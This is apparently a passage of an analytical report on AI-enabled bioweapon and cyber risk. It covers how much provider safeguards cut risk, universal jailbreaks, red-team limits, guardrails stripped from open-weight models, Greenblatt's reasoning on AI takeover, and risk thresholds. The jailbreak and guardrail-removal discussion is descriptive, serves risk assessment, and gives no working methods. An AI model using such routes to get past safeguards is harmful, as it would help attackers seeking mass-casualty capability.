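The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% removes 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or 89%. This is very close to the illustrative 0.9, but it is not an estimate of what providers achieve, because screening could also stop people who never use AI. If screening alone halved the risk from everyone, model safeguards would only have to lower it from 1.25% to 0.8% to account for the rest of the fall, and their e would be 47%. The fall also depends on the whole industry keeping parameters private, which no single company can ensure.

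The experts forecast the effect of such measures but did not test any. Their median forecast stayed slightly above the 0.3% baseline even with screening included. They apparently did not expect these measures to expose or stop enough other plotters to bring the risk below its level before the AI advance.

### When safeguards fail together

When an attacker needs many answers, e can depend almost entirely on how many attackers have a universal jailbreak and hardly at all on the classifier's average score. Suppose an attacker needs thirty answers and the classifier misses one harmful request in ten. With a single try at each question and independent misses, the chance of getting all thirty is 1 in 10³⁰. But if one attacker in a hundred has a universal jailbreak, about one in a hundred gets all thirty.

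Anthropic is therefore right to concentrate on universal jailbreaks. It notes that many of the ones it finds exploit overlapping weaknesses, so one fix may block several. Overlap can also help attackers, because one new weakness might open three of the routes Anthropic identifies at once. Some people might use it to discover a jailbreak, others might buy that jailbreak, and it might eventually become public.

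Different layers can also fail together, as blocking and logging did on the contractor platforms. Multiplying their failure rates would have badly underestimated the chance that both would be missing.

Clymer and colleagues claim in their safety case that safeguards will stay in place, partly because nobody outside the company seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove them. Anthropic, however, switched off its own safeguards by mistake. The gap lasted eleven months, compared with three in the simulation, although only contractors could have used it.

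### When one answer is enough

The assumption that attackers need sustained help is plausible for a complete beginner, but less so for a trained person who is stuck on one step. A beginner with a 50% chance of passing each of ten steps has about a 0.1% chance of passing them all, and an answer that makes one step certain raises this only to about 0.2%. A trained person might have a 90% chance at each of nine steps but only a 5% chance at the tenth. One answer that raised the tenth to 50% would increase the overall chance from about 2% to 19%.

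Mowshowitz objects to the August report, arguing that an attacker may have only one or a few bottlenecks and that a single conversation could remove them. He says Anthropic replies that models' poor strategic judgement makes a single conversation unlikely to help much. Poor judgement would matter more to someone who wanted the model to plan the whole project than to someone with one technical question.

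Anthropic says it would have less confidence in the protection if short conversations do help attackers. It would still expect some protection because the classifiers also try to block brief requests and many jailbreaks seem to make answers worse.

For cyber misuse, the assumption that a project takes a long time is often false. The criminal who collected credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours would have finished long before a one-month response took effect. Clymer and colleagues say their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm, and they leave very fast attacks as an open question. An estimator should not use a value of e from biology for cyber misuse.

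### Attackers nobody has tested

A red team's results apply to attackers only if the testers are at least as good as the attackers at getting past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues try to ensure this by hiring people with experience in the work, paying them well for success and giving them at least the resources a novice would have. They also want testers to have no stake in the company that might make them less eager to find problems.

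But even good testers can miss many jailbreaks. Mowshowitz reads the August report as showing that the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. If so, the number of jailbreaks Anthropic knows about depends heavily on who tests for them. A developer that relied only on its bounty programme would have estimated a longer evasion time, and therefore a higher e, for the same safeguards.

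Anthropic's automated red-teaming system raises the same problem, because it matched or beat every human submission in the comparison. A novice could not build such a system today, but might later be able to use one that someone else built. The difference in skill between testers and attackers would then matter much less. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

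A value of e applies only to a particular set of safeguards at a particular time. To estimate the risk for all of next year, an estimator needs a range for e that allows for a sudden drop. If e were 0.95 for eleven months and zero for one, it would average about 0.87, and AI would add more than two and a half times as much risk as it would with no lapse.

### The developer as judge

Anthropic chooses the threat model, runs most of the tests, decides what to redact and writes the conclusions. It has more information than any outsider, but it has a commercial interest in concluding that it can release its models. Outsiders cannot check the eighth route at all, because Anthropic removed it from the public version. Withholding details that might help an attacker is reasonable, but an independent reviewer with confidential access could still examine them.

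One such review, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covered a different part of the February report, where Anthropic claimed that the risk from automated research was very low. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim and that the argument had significant problems with rigour. The updated review already took account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make but that had not yet been made public. This does not show that the section on biological weapons has the same faults, but a developer's own judgement that a risk is "very low" is not enough by itself.

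The August report could have had more outside scrutiny. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help oversee the company, can demand an external review but had not done so, according to The Next Web. Anthropic did ask an instance of Claude Mythos 5 to compare the draft with internal messages, documents and code. The model made some real criticisms, which Anthropic published, but a company's own model is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer.

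Anthropic also sets the threshold against which it judges its models. For new biological weapons, the threshold used to be whether AI could "significantly help" attackers. Now it is whether AI can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic believes its models may provide significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, acknowledging that they may provide significant uplift would have come close to saying that they met the threshold.

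To Anthropic's credit, most of the evidence against its February verdict comes from Anthropic itself, which found the contractor problem, published it and raised its own risk rating. A company that looked less carefully could have reported "very low" both times, so a reader who compares developers' verdicts without knowing how thoroughly each one investigated may trust the wrong company.

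## Where provider monitoring does not reach

A provider can block and monitor only the people who use its models. Someone who wants to avoid its safeguards can download an open-weight model, obtain a stolen one, use a provider with weaker safeguards, or use an account exempt from blocking. The fraction e, the share of AI's added risk that safeguards remove, applies to attackers who have none of these alternatives.

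### What each route avoids

| Route | Who can still block answers | Who can still see the use |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on the attacker's own machine | Nobody | Nobody |
| Open-weight model on rented servers | The hosting company, if it checks | The hosting company, if it checks |
| Stolen weights | Nobody | Nobody |
| Provider with weaker safeguards | That provider, less reliably | That provider, if it looks |
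| Account exempt from blocking | Nobody | The original provider, unless logging is off too |

Open-weight models are the most important gap in provider monitoring because a release is permanent. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, points out that developers cannot recall a released model and that users can get past its built-in safeguards. The computer scientist Stephen Casper estimates in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that retraining an open model for harm costs a few thousand dollars at most.

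Many people have already removed the guardrails from AI models. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, sent more than 130 models requests a terrorist might make. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, open and closed models scored similarly, but every copy with its guardrails removed failed. One small Meta model scored 97 out of 100 before the change and about 3 after. The largest public library of models held more than 29,000 entries advertised as uncensored or without safeguards. That count is a poor measure of the danger because a model that never refuses may still know too little to help.

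A thief who publishes stolen weights makes the model open-weight. A government that steals weights may prefer to keep them to itself, in which case the model would help its own weapons scientists but not a lone attacker.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which sets out a minimum standard from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that safeguards vary greatly between companies and between fields, and that testers could get past some of them quickly and cheaply. Someone refused by one model can therefore try others, as the reseller's platform in Anthropic's first biological case did automatically.

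Exempt users avoid blocking, but the provider can still notice what they do. The contractors on Anthropic's feedback platforms escaped both until April 2026.

### Adding substitution to the formula

Let s be the share of attackers who have an equally useful model that nobody monitors. Safeguards do nothing to these people, so the share of AI's added risk that safeguards remove falls from e to e × (1 − s):

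risk = baseline + (1 − e × (1 − s)) × AI increase

With Righetti's figures, e = 0.9 and s = 0.5, the annual probability of an epidemic is 0.15% + 0.55 × 0.90%, or about 0.65%. Without the alternative model, it was 0.24%.

| Share with an unmonitored model (s) | Annual risk, e = 0.9 | Annual risk, e = 0.99 | Annual risk if nobody using a monitored model succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24% | 0.16% | 0% |
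| 0.1 | 0.32% | 0.25% | 0.11% |
| 0.25 | 0.44% | 0.38% | 0.26% |
| 0.5 | 0.65% | 0.60% | 0.53% |
| 1 | 1.05% | 1.05% | 1.05% |

When s is 0.5, improving a provider's safeguards from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the risk by about 0.04 percentage points, while halving s to 0.25 lowers it by 0.20 percentage points.

Detection also loses much of its value. The last column shows the risk if providers expose every plotter they can see and the police stop them all. Even then, the risk is below the 0.15% baseline only if s is less than about one in seven. The police might still use ordinary means, such as a tip from a supplier, to catch some of the plotters whom providers cannot see.

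Strictly, s should be a share of the risk, not of the people. If one attacker in ten runs a private model, and that attacker is a trained biologist who is far more likely to succeed than the other nine, s is well above 0.1.

s is not independent of e either. A plotter who is refused by one model may try another, so stricter blocking by one company can push people towards models that nobody monitors. A provider that quietly investigates a suspicious account may learn more than one that blocks the first question, but it has to accept some risk in the meantime.

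### Why an attacker might not switch

An open model may be less capable than the best model. Suppose half of all attackers switch to an open model that adds half as much to their chance of success as the best model would. If e is 0.9 for the other attackers, the annual risk is 0.42%, compared with 0.65% if the open model were as good as the best one.

Cost is probably a weaker barrier. The strongest open models are too large for an ordinary laptop, but an attacker can rent servers. Righetti estimates that laboratory equipment would cost $30,000, and anyone who can afford that can probably afford the computing too. The company renting out the servers could notice misuse, although it may not look at what its customers run.

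Many attackers may use whatever AI systems they already know. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* describes interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. They said the group had used major frontier systems since 2023 to improve its weapons and tactics and to study failed attacks. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* also expects extremists to use AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software. Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists were using the models it studied, apart from one extremist chatbot.

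This is some reason to think that s is well below one, but the evidence concerns conventional violence, for which attackers may have had little reason to switch models. Homeland Security News Wire reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when investigators from the US Government Accountability Office prompted them. A plotter whose requests were blocked by a biological classifier every day would have a much stronger motive to find another model. A reseller's customers do not need to know that other models exist, because the reseller can choose the model for them.

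### What a lag of months buys

Open models are only months behind closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the gap at about four months on its general capabilities index. In July, the UK AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that open models "pretty reliably stay about six months behind". He expects an open model to match the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026.

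None of these figures measures the lag in biology. It could be longer there if developers of open models leave biological data out of training. It could also matter less than it seems, because higher test scores have not reliably meant more help in the laboratory.

Claude Opus 4, the first model behind Anthropic's stricter safeguards, came out in May 2025. If the general figures do apply, open models lag by four to seven months and reached its level by about the end of 2025. The safeguards on Opus 4 would now do little to keep that level of help from someone willing to switch to an open model. Monitoring the newest models would still matter, because it restricts access to capabilities that open models do not yet have.

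Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January, with an e of 0.9, and in July an equally good open model appears that every attacker can use. The formula gives an annual rate of risk of 0.24% for the first six months and 1.05% for the next six, an average of about 0.65% over the year. From the second year the rate is 1.05%, unless defenders have used the delay to lower it. Monitoring protects even less against slow projects, because someone who needs a year to make a virus can start with the monitored model's rivals and finish with the new open model.

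A six-month lag is useful in cybersecurity, where defenders can find and repair many flaws before criminals have the same tools. Biological defences tend to take longer. A government is unlikely to pass and enforce a law on DNA screening in six months, let alone improve ventilation in public buildings or stockpile protective equipment. For biological defence, the main benefit of the lag is warning, because tests of today's closed models indicate what anyone may be able to download next year.

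### The exposure multiplier

Anterola and colleagues represent release conditions with a single number, the exposure multiplier, which they set separately for different types of attacker. The multiplier is 1 for public access through an API, and the harm that AI adds is proportional to it. Applying their values to their cyber estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which has a $500 billion baseline, gives the following totals.

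| How the developer releases the model | Added annual cyber losses | Overall multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion | 2.0 |
| Public API | $67.9 billion | 1.0 |
| API with safety filters | $39.3 billion | 0.58 |
| API for vetted users | $0.32 billion | 0.005 |
| Inside the company only | Under $0.01 billion | Close to 0 |

The multiplier for open weights can exceed 1 because people can copy the model, retrain it, remove its safeguards and build it into automated tools. However, no data support the factor of two. Anterola and colleagues call the multipliers "uncited author priors" and say that replacing them would require audits of how often impostors pass identity checks, how often users evade monitoring, how many accounts are stolen and how secure the weights are. Some of these figures may not be publicly available.

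The vetted-access figure is the most likely to mislead. To keep added losses below $1 billion a year, vetting would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. The 0.5% multiplier is well within that limit, but it is an assumption, so Anterola and colleagues treat it as a goal for auditors to check.

The multiplier also applies to only one model at a time. Suppose that half of attackers use the filtered API and half have an open model of equal ability. Splitting the totals in the table gives about $88 billion a year, which is more than a public API without filters would add if no open model existed. The company with the filters could still correctly report a low marginal risk.

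For biology, they give no comparable totals, because they found too little data to estimate the harm in the first place.

### Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths a year

Ryan Greenblatt's *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025) estimates the harm from openly releasing models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that release would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, "with a lot of uncertainty". His baseline is a world in which nobody releases such a model and closed models have high-quality safeguards. In the formula's terms, he is estimating the effect of raising s from zero to nearly one while e is high.

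Greenblatt bases his estimate on COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thinks open release would raise the annual chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would require either an increase of about 0.33 points or some pandemics much worse than COVID-19. He expects the harm to have a long tail. He also worries that a widely reported early attack could inspire imitators, as mass shootings have in the United States.

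Vasco Grilo, commenting on the post, compared the guess with past deaths from epidemics and pandemics. He calculated that epidemics and pandemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023. At the 2025 population, that is about 2.36 million deaths a year, so another 100,000 would be a 4.24% increase.

Grilo was questioning the figure more than refuting it, and added that he had little idea whether it was too low or too high. Past averages cannot settle the question because they come overwhelmingly from natural outbreaks, and the frequency of natural pandemics is no evidence of how many people would start one on purpose. The comparison still shows that the guess is less extreme than it sounds, and that an increase of this size would be impossible to see in mortality records.

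Greenblatt replied that he knew of formal models based on expert surveys that were not yet public. The survey by Williams and colleagues came out the following month. Its median expert thought one AI advance would raise the annual chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths by 1.2 percentage points. For that increase to add 100,000 expected deaths a year, the epidemics would have to kill about 8 million people on average.

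### The case for openness

OpenAI has said that the benefits of open weights include research on models' internal workings, use on people's own devices and creative modification. Greenblatt doubts that ordinary benefits could justify 100,000 deaths. He values a life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Openness alone would have to raise economic output by about 0.1% to 1% to offset that damage.

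He nevertheless thinks that releasing such models is probably worth the risk, because it could help reduce the larger danger that AI systems eventually take control from humanity. He puts the chance of that at roughly 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of people through takeover and other causes. Safety researchers outside the companies can retrain open models and study their inner workings, and the public may take the danger more seriously if they can see what AI does.

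Such research would have to reduce the loss Greenblatt expects by only a small fraction to justify a year of open release. Twenty per cent of the world's population is about 1.6 billion people, so a reduction of more than one part in 16,000 would outweigh 100,000 deaths. But open release would do net harm if it increased the loss at all, and Greenblatt notes that open models may also help outsiders build more powerful AI. Nobody can measure an effect this small, so his conclusion depends on a judgement about whether open release would raise or lower the expected loss.

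The argument also depends on how likely AI takeover is. He says the harm from open release would probably outweigh the benefits if governments and companies were going to handle future risks sensibly, and that the benefits would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. He does not campaign for open release, and he advises people who worry mainly about takeover not to campaign against it for models at this level of ability.

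His view changes for more capable models. He thinks open release would probably be bad once models can speed up AI research substantially, perhaps by half, or survive and copy themselves without human help. He is less certain about models that speed up the development of new biological weapons, but expects the risk to be much higher once models can do this. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which suggests that an open model of the same ability might be close to that point.

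### Making open models less dangerous

A developer's only chance to test an open model is before publishing the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore prioritizes tests of worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm.

As a test before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the larger one to be as capable as it could make it in biology and hacking. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company placed below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. In biology, it was at most slightly ahead of other open models. OpenAI took these results as support for release.

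The comparison with o3 offers only limited reassurance. By April 2025, o3 had matched a top team of virologists on a written test, and Greenblatt put the chance that it could already give amateurs substantial help at perhaps 35%. Later users may also find better ways to retrain gpt-oss than OpenAI did, and OpenAI cannot withdraw the model if they do.

Developers can also remove hazardous material from the training data, so that a model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats. The resulting models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the conversation, for example by a search tool.

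Greenblatt guesses that filtering or similar methods might reduce the risk from open models by a factor of two or three. In the example with an s of 0.5 and an e of 0.9, that would lower the annual risk from 0.65% to between 0.35% and 0.42%. But every developer of a capable open model would have to use such methods, because attackers can choose a model without these protections.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes deciding on each release based on the model's capabilities and the conditions at the time. One condition could be how well suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. Greenblatt thinks much better screening could remove most of the risk at the capability level he considers. Unlike a classifier, screening works no matter which model the attacker used.

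### Which model the first attack might use

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October, works backward from a hypothetical major attack to the mistakes that led to it. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the attack would probably involve an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. He uses the state laws' threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so the attack could be much smaller than an epidemic.

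The formula supports him on biology. If s is 0.5 and e is 0.9, attackers with an unmonitored model account for about 81% of the total risk, although they are only half of the attackers. The prediction is less certain for bombings and other conventional attacks, where the best-known chatbots have given investigators usable plans and attackers have less need to go elsewhere.

If a closed model is involved, people will also need to have agreed beforehand on what counts as poor safeguards, because any model that helped to kill 50 people will look badly protected afterwards.

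## The largest losses and how they drive decisions

The first major attack involving AI may kill dozens of people rather than millions. Most of the expected harm still comes from much larger and rarer attacks, because one epidemic could kill more people than thousands of ordinary attacks.

Consider an invented biological attack with a 70% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 25% chance of killing 1 million and a 5% chance of killing 30 million. The average number of deaths is

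0.70 × 10,000 + 0.25 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 30,000,000 ≈ 1.76 million

The rarest outcome accounts for 1.5 million of these deaths, or 85%, although most attacks of this kind would kill 10,000 people. An estimator who overlooked that outcome and added its 5% probability to that of the smallest outcome would get an average of about 260,000, nearly seven times too low. Statisticians call this pattern a heavy tail, meaning that outcomes many times larger than the typical one are rare but common enough to have a large effect on the average.

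An exceedance curve gives the probability that losses will reach or pass each level. If the invented attack happens about once in a hundred years, its curve passes through these points:

| Deaths | Chance that an attack kills at least this many | Chance in any one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 1% |
| 1 million | 30% | 0.3% |
| 30 million | 5% | 0.05% |

Two risks can have the same average but very different curves. A 1% annual chance of 10,000 deaths and a 0.001% annual chance of 10 million both come to 100 expected deaths a year, but a government might reasonably prepare for them differently.

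### Deaths per epidemic

Because nobody is known to have started an epidemic on purpose, Righetti uses natural epidemics to estimate how many people a deliberate one would kill. Most of the sources he compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, although one study of twentieth-century influenza pandemics gives about 20 million. Much of the average comes from a small chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100 million people. Without such epidemics, the range falls to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

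He settles on 2.5 million deaths, with a 90% interval from 100,000 to 10 million. Natural epidemics are an imperfect guide because an attacker might choose the virus that is easiest to make rather than the deadliest, but would also try to avoid a mild one. The forecasters he surveyed thought a human-caused epidemic with over 100 million deaths was much less likely than the historical data imply. In an appendix, he also gives an average of only about 300,000 deaths, citing one of his main sources, a study of epidemics since 1600 by Marani and colleagues.

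### Median or average

With these values, Righetti's simulation gives 2,000 deaths a year today (90% interval: 146 to 35,000). If AI passes his two tests and has no safeguards, the figure rises to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). The 305,000 is a yearly average under pessimistic assumptions, not the number of deaths in a bad year.

He calls the central figures "expected deaths", but his charts show that they are medians. That would explain why he gives 2,000 deaths a year, when multiplying an annual probability of 0.15% by 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives 3,750.

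Some runs of the simulation give many times more than 14,000 deaths a year, which raises the average but not the median. The intervals suggest that the results roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If so, the averages are about four times the medians, or around 8,000 deaths a year today and 58,000 with AI. AI would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year, compared with a difference of 12,000 between the medians.

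Weighing lives saved against costs requires the average, because leaving out the worst runs leaves out most of the deaths a policy could prevent. But the average also depends most on the assumptions hardest to check, so a decision-maker should see both figures. Righetti's reviewers became less certain at each stage of the calculation. Their typical 90% interval spans about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the probability of an epidemic and three for expected deaths.

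### A deadlier virus and a longer period

Righetti also considers a scenario in which AI or another technology helps discover a virus that could cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19. He keeps the number of capable people the same, but raises the chance that a release becomes an epidemic from 20% to 30% and the deaths per epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million. The annual probability rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but annual deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000, which is 50,000 more than today. Their interval runs from 4,000 to 985,000. A forecast that gave only the probability of an attack would not show most of this change.

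Annual probabilities can also make a risk look smaller than it is over the life of a policy. At 1.05% a year, the chance of at least one epidemic in ten years is

1 − (1 − 0.0105)^10 ≈ 10%

At today's 0.15%, it is about 1.5%. This assumes the risk stays constant, but better AI could raise it and better defences could lower it.

### What past attacks show about the tail

Terrorist attacks provide far more data than deliberate epidemics. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) analysed 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. Above about ten deaths, the death tolls fit a power law, with the probability of x deaths proportional to x^−2.4. The probability of at least x deaths then falls as x^−1.4. Under this fit, attacks that kill at least 1,000 people are about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 100.

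They removed the September 11 attack on New York, which they count as 2,749 deaths, and fitted curves to the remaining attacks, the largest of which killed about 500. They then estimated the probability of at least one attack as large as September 11 over the forty years. The power law gave 30% or 35%, depending on where they started the tail. Two other curves, which the data could not rule out, gave 19% and 11%. The estimates therefore differed about threefold depending on the curve, even though September 11 was less than six times as large as the next largest attack.

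The estimates disagree more as they extrapolate further beyond the data. Extending the power law to attacks with at least 1 million deaths gives about one every 430,000 years. For international attacks, in which the attackers and targets come from different countries, Clauset and Woodard found an exponent of 1.93 instead of 2.4. Extending that curve gives about one every 15,000 years. The two extrapolations cannot both be right, because the full set includes every international attack and so must have at least as many attacks of that size.

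By contrast, Righetti's figures imply an epidemic that kills at least a million people roughly once in a thousand years, even without better AI. A curve fitted mostly to bombings and shootings is weak evidence about epidemics, whether it suggests a higher or lower risk.

Statisticians disagree about how far such curves can be extended. One response to the study, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), argues that predicting rare events from history alone is a problem. Clauset and Woodard reply in *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) that attack sizes follow a regular enough pattern worldwide for smaller attacks to help estimate the probability of large ones.

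The regularity supports a modest extrapolation, from 500 deaths to a few thousand with similar weapons. It is much less useful when technology changes who can attack and how. Clauset and Woodard assume that the processes behind terrorism stay roughly the same, and warn that this is unlikely to hold in the long term. Even under this assumption, their estimates of the probability of another attack as large as September 11 between 2012 and 2021 ranged from 4% to 94%, depending on the curve used and the number of attacks each year.

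### Where to cut off the tail

Some power laws have no finite average unless the analyst sets a maximum loss. With an exponent of 2.4, attacks that kill between 100,000 and 1 million people contribute 40% as much to the average as attacks that kill between 10,000 and 100,000, and each further tenfold increase in deaths reduces the contribution by the same factor. With an exponent of 1.93, each tenfold range contributes about 17% more than the one before, so the average keeps growing as the maximum rises.

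At an exponent of exactly 2, every tenfold step in the death toll contributes the same amount to expected deaths. There are five such steps between 10,000 and 1 billion deaths. An estimator who stops at 10 million omits two of them, and so 40% of the expected deaths.

Righetti warned his reviewers about this problem and let them set a maximum number of deaths. In one of his examples, cutting off a curve at 10 million deaths lowers the average from 2.7 million to 1.7 million. One of the studies he uses leaves out epidemics with more than 1 billion deaths. The only obvious maximum is the world's population, about 8 billion. A lower one needs a reason, such as evidence that quarantines or changes in people's behaviour would stop a disease before it spread that far.

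Setting a maximum below the whole population also rules out extinction. This can matter even if extinction is extremely unlikely. A one-in-a-million annual chance of killing everyone adds 8,000 expected deaths a year, two-thirds of the 12,000 that Righetti attributes to AI. The loss is far larger if the lives of future generations also count.

Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from a one-in-a-billion chance. No past attack or epidemic came close to killing everyone, and a disease that did kill everyone would have to reach isolated communities and kill people with unusual resistance. An estimator can give two totals, one for losses up to a stated level and one that includes extinction, so that readers can see how much of the result depends on a probability that nobody can check.

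### Fewer attackers, but more skilled ones

Safeguards can change the average size of an attack as well as the number of attacks. They work best against novices, who need a lot of help, so experts make up a larger share of the remaining attackers. Righetti assumes that an epidemic would kill the same number of people whoever started it, but one of his reviewers expected that molecular biologists with PhDs could cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as science graduates.

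The table uses a smaller difference. It combines the probabilities from Righetti's summary table with invented average death tolls of 10 million for an epidemic started by a biology PhD and 1 million for one started by anyone else.

| Situation | Annual probability of an epidemic | Average deaths per epidemic | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.17% | 7.3 million | 12,600 |
| AI without safeguards | 1.38% | 2.6 million | 35,500 |
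| Safeguards remove 90% of AI's added risk in every group | 0.29% | 5.1 million | 14,900 |
| Safeguards remove 90% for others but nothing for PhDs | 0.40% | 6.4 million | 25,700 |

In the last row, safeguards remove 81% of the epidemics that AI would have added but only 43% of the deaths. A provider that reported only the 81% would greatly overstate its protection. This could happen in practice, because Anthropic's biological classifier mainly targets novices.

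The result depends on experts being able to cause deadlier epidemics than novices. If they use the same known viruses as novices, the number of deaths may depend mostly on the virus and the public-health response. If Montague is right that a new agent needs a large testing programme, that would also limit what a lone expert could do. Well-resourced teams could more plausibly cause deadlier epidemics, but Righetti's model leaves them out.

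### Turning an estimate into a limit

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of limit that a company could use when deciding whether to release a model. A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable likelihood and severity of harm. A capability threshold specifies what a model can do before it needs stronger safeguards.

A threshold based on expected harm and one based on capabilities can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Anterola and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to additional expected harm, while OpenAI's "High" threshold refers to abilities such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

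Risk thresholds address what the public cares about, and they allow comparisons between different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. But they require risk estimates, which are still very unreliable, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

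For example, a regulator might decide that AI may add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. In the calculation from Righetti's summary table, each percentage point of laboratory success among science graduates adds about 0.04 percentage points of risk. A gain of 2.5 points in their success would therefore reach the regulator's limit, and a company would need stronger safeguards for any model that helped them that much. If AI also doubled the number of graduates willing to try, a gain of about 0.8 points would reach the limit.

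Current trials are too imprecise for a company to enforce either limit. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, could not rule out a gain as large as 6.9 points. A company would need a much larger trial or a more cautious rule, such as adding safeguards whenever the upper end of the estimated range is above the limit.

Other industries have numerical limits, but they vary widely. Koessler and colleagues report that British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat an annual probability of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for accidents that kill 1,000 people. A Swiss rule for fixed installations and tunnels sets the limit for such accidents at 1 in a billion. In Righetti's model, AI raises the probability of events that kill at least ten times as many people by 0.9 percentage points, which is 90 times the British limit. The comparison is rough because the industrial limits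 cover particular activities in one country, while people around the world can use the same AI model.

Many industries set two limits on risk. An activity whose risk is above the higher limit cannot go ahead. If the risk is between the two limits, the company must keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. This approach could suit AI because it would require a company to keep improving its safeguards even after its models met the minimum standard. Critics say the rule is vague and can discourage innovation.

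The period covered also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might fit a company's planning cycle but note that developing a biological weapon could take several years. Counting only attacks in the year after a release would leave out much of the harm.

### Pricing deaths and benefits

Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year, using a US government value of $8.75 million per death, adjusted for inflation. The total excludes economic damage, which he estimates at another $0.57 million per death. Other methods in his appendix value a life at $1.3 million to $3 million, which would reduce the total to between $16 billion and $36 billion a year.

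The choice between the median and the average matters about as much. At 50,000 additional deaths a year, each valued at $8.75 million, the loss is almost $440 billion. The same simulation can therefore give an annual loss of $16 billion or one nearly thirty times as high, even when the assumptions about viruses, terrorists and AI are the same.

A release also has benefits, such as faster medical research. To decide whether to add safeguards, a company should count only the benefits that the safeguards would block. Suppose safeguards prevent 90% of the 12,000 deaths but delay research that would have saved 2,000 lives a year. The safeguards would still save a net 8,800 lives. If that research would have saved 15,000 lives instead, the safeguards would do more harm than good, and the company would need to make them more precise or give more researchers vetted access.

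Benefits are also hard to value in money. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators used airline revenue to estimate how much benefit society expects in return for a given risk of death. Company revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, because it may not reflect the value of fundamental scientific advances.

Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 *Risk Report* that its development and release of AI to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test". It judged that the risks were low and that continuing kept the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things. The argument may be right, but readers cannot check it by comparing total risk with total benefit, because Anthropic gave its overall judgments of risk in words. Part of the claimed benefit also depends on Anthropic using its position well.

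### Who decides what is acceptable

AI companies now make most of these judgements when they decide whether to release a model, although people who never use their products share the risk. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate body to set risk thresholds. Regulators would have to decide how to value lives and future generations, and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Setting the threshold before anyone estimates a model's risk would also make it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

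Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about possible attackers and weaknesses in public defences, so neither has all the information it needs. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company could be required to notify its board or a regulator when an estimate exceeds the threshold, and that either might have the power to stop the release. The decision would then take the estimate into account without depending on one uncertain number alone.

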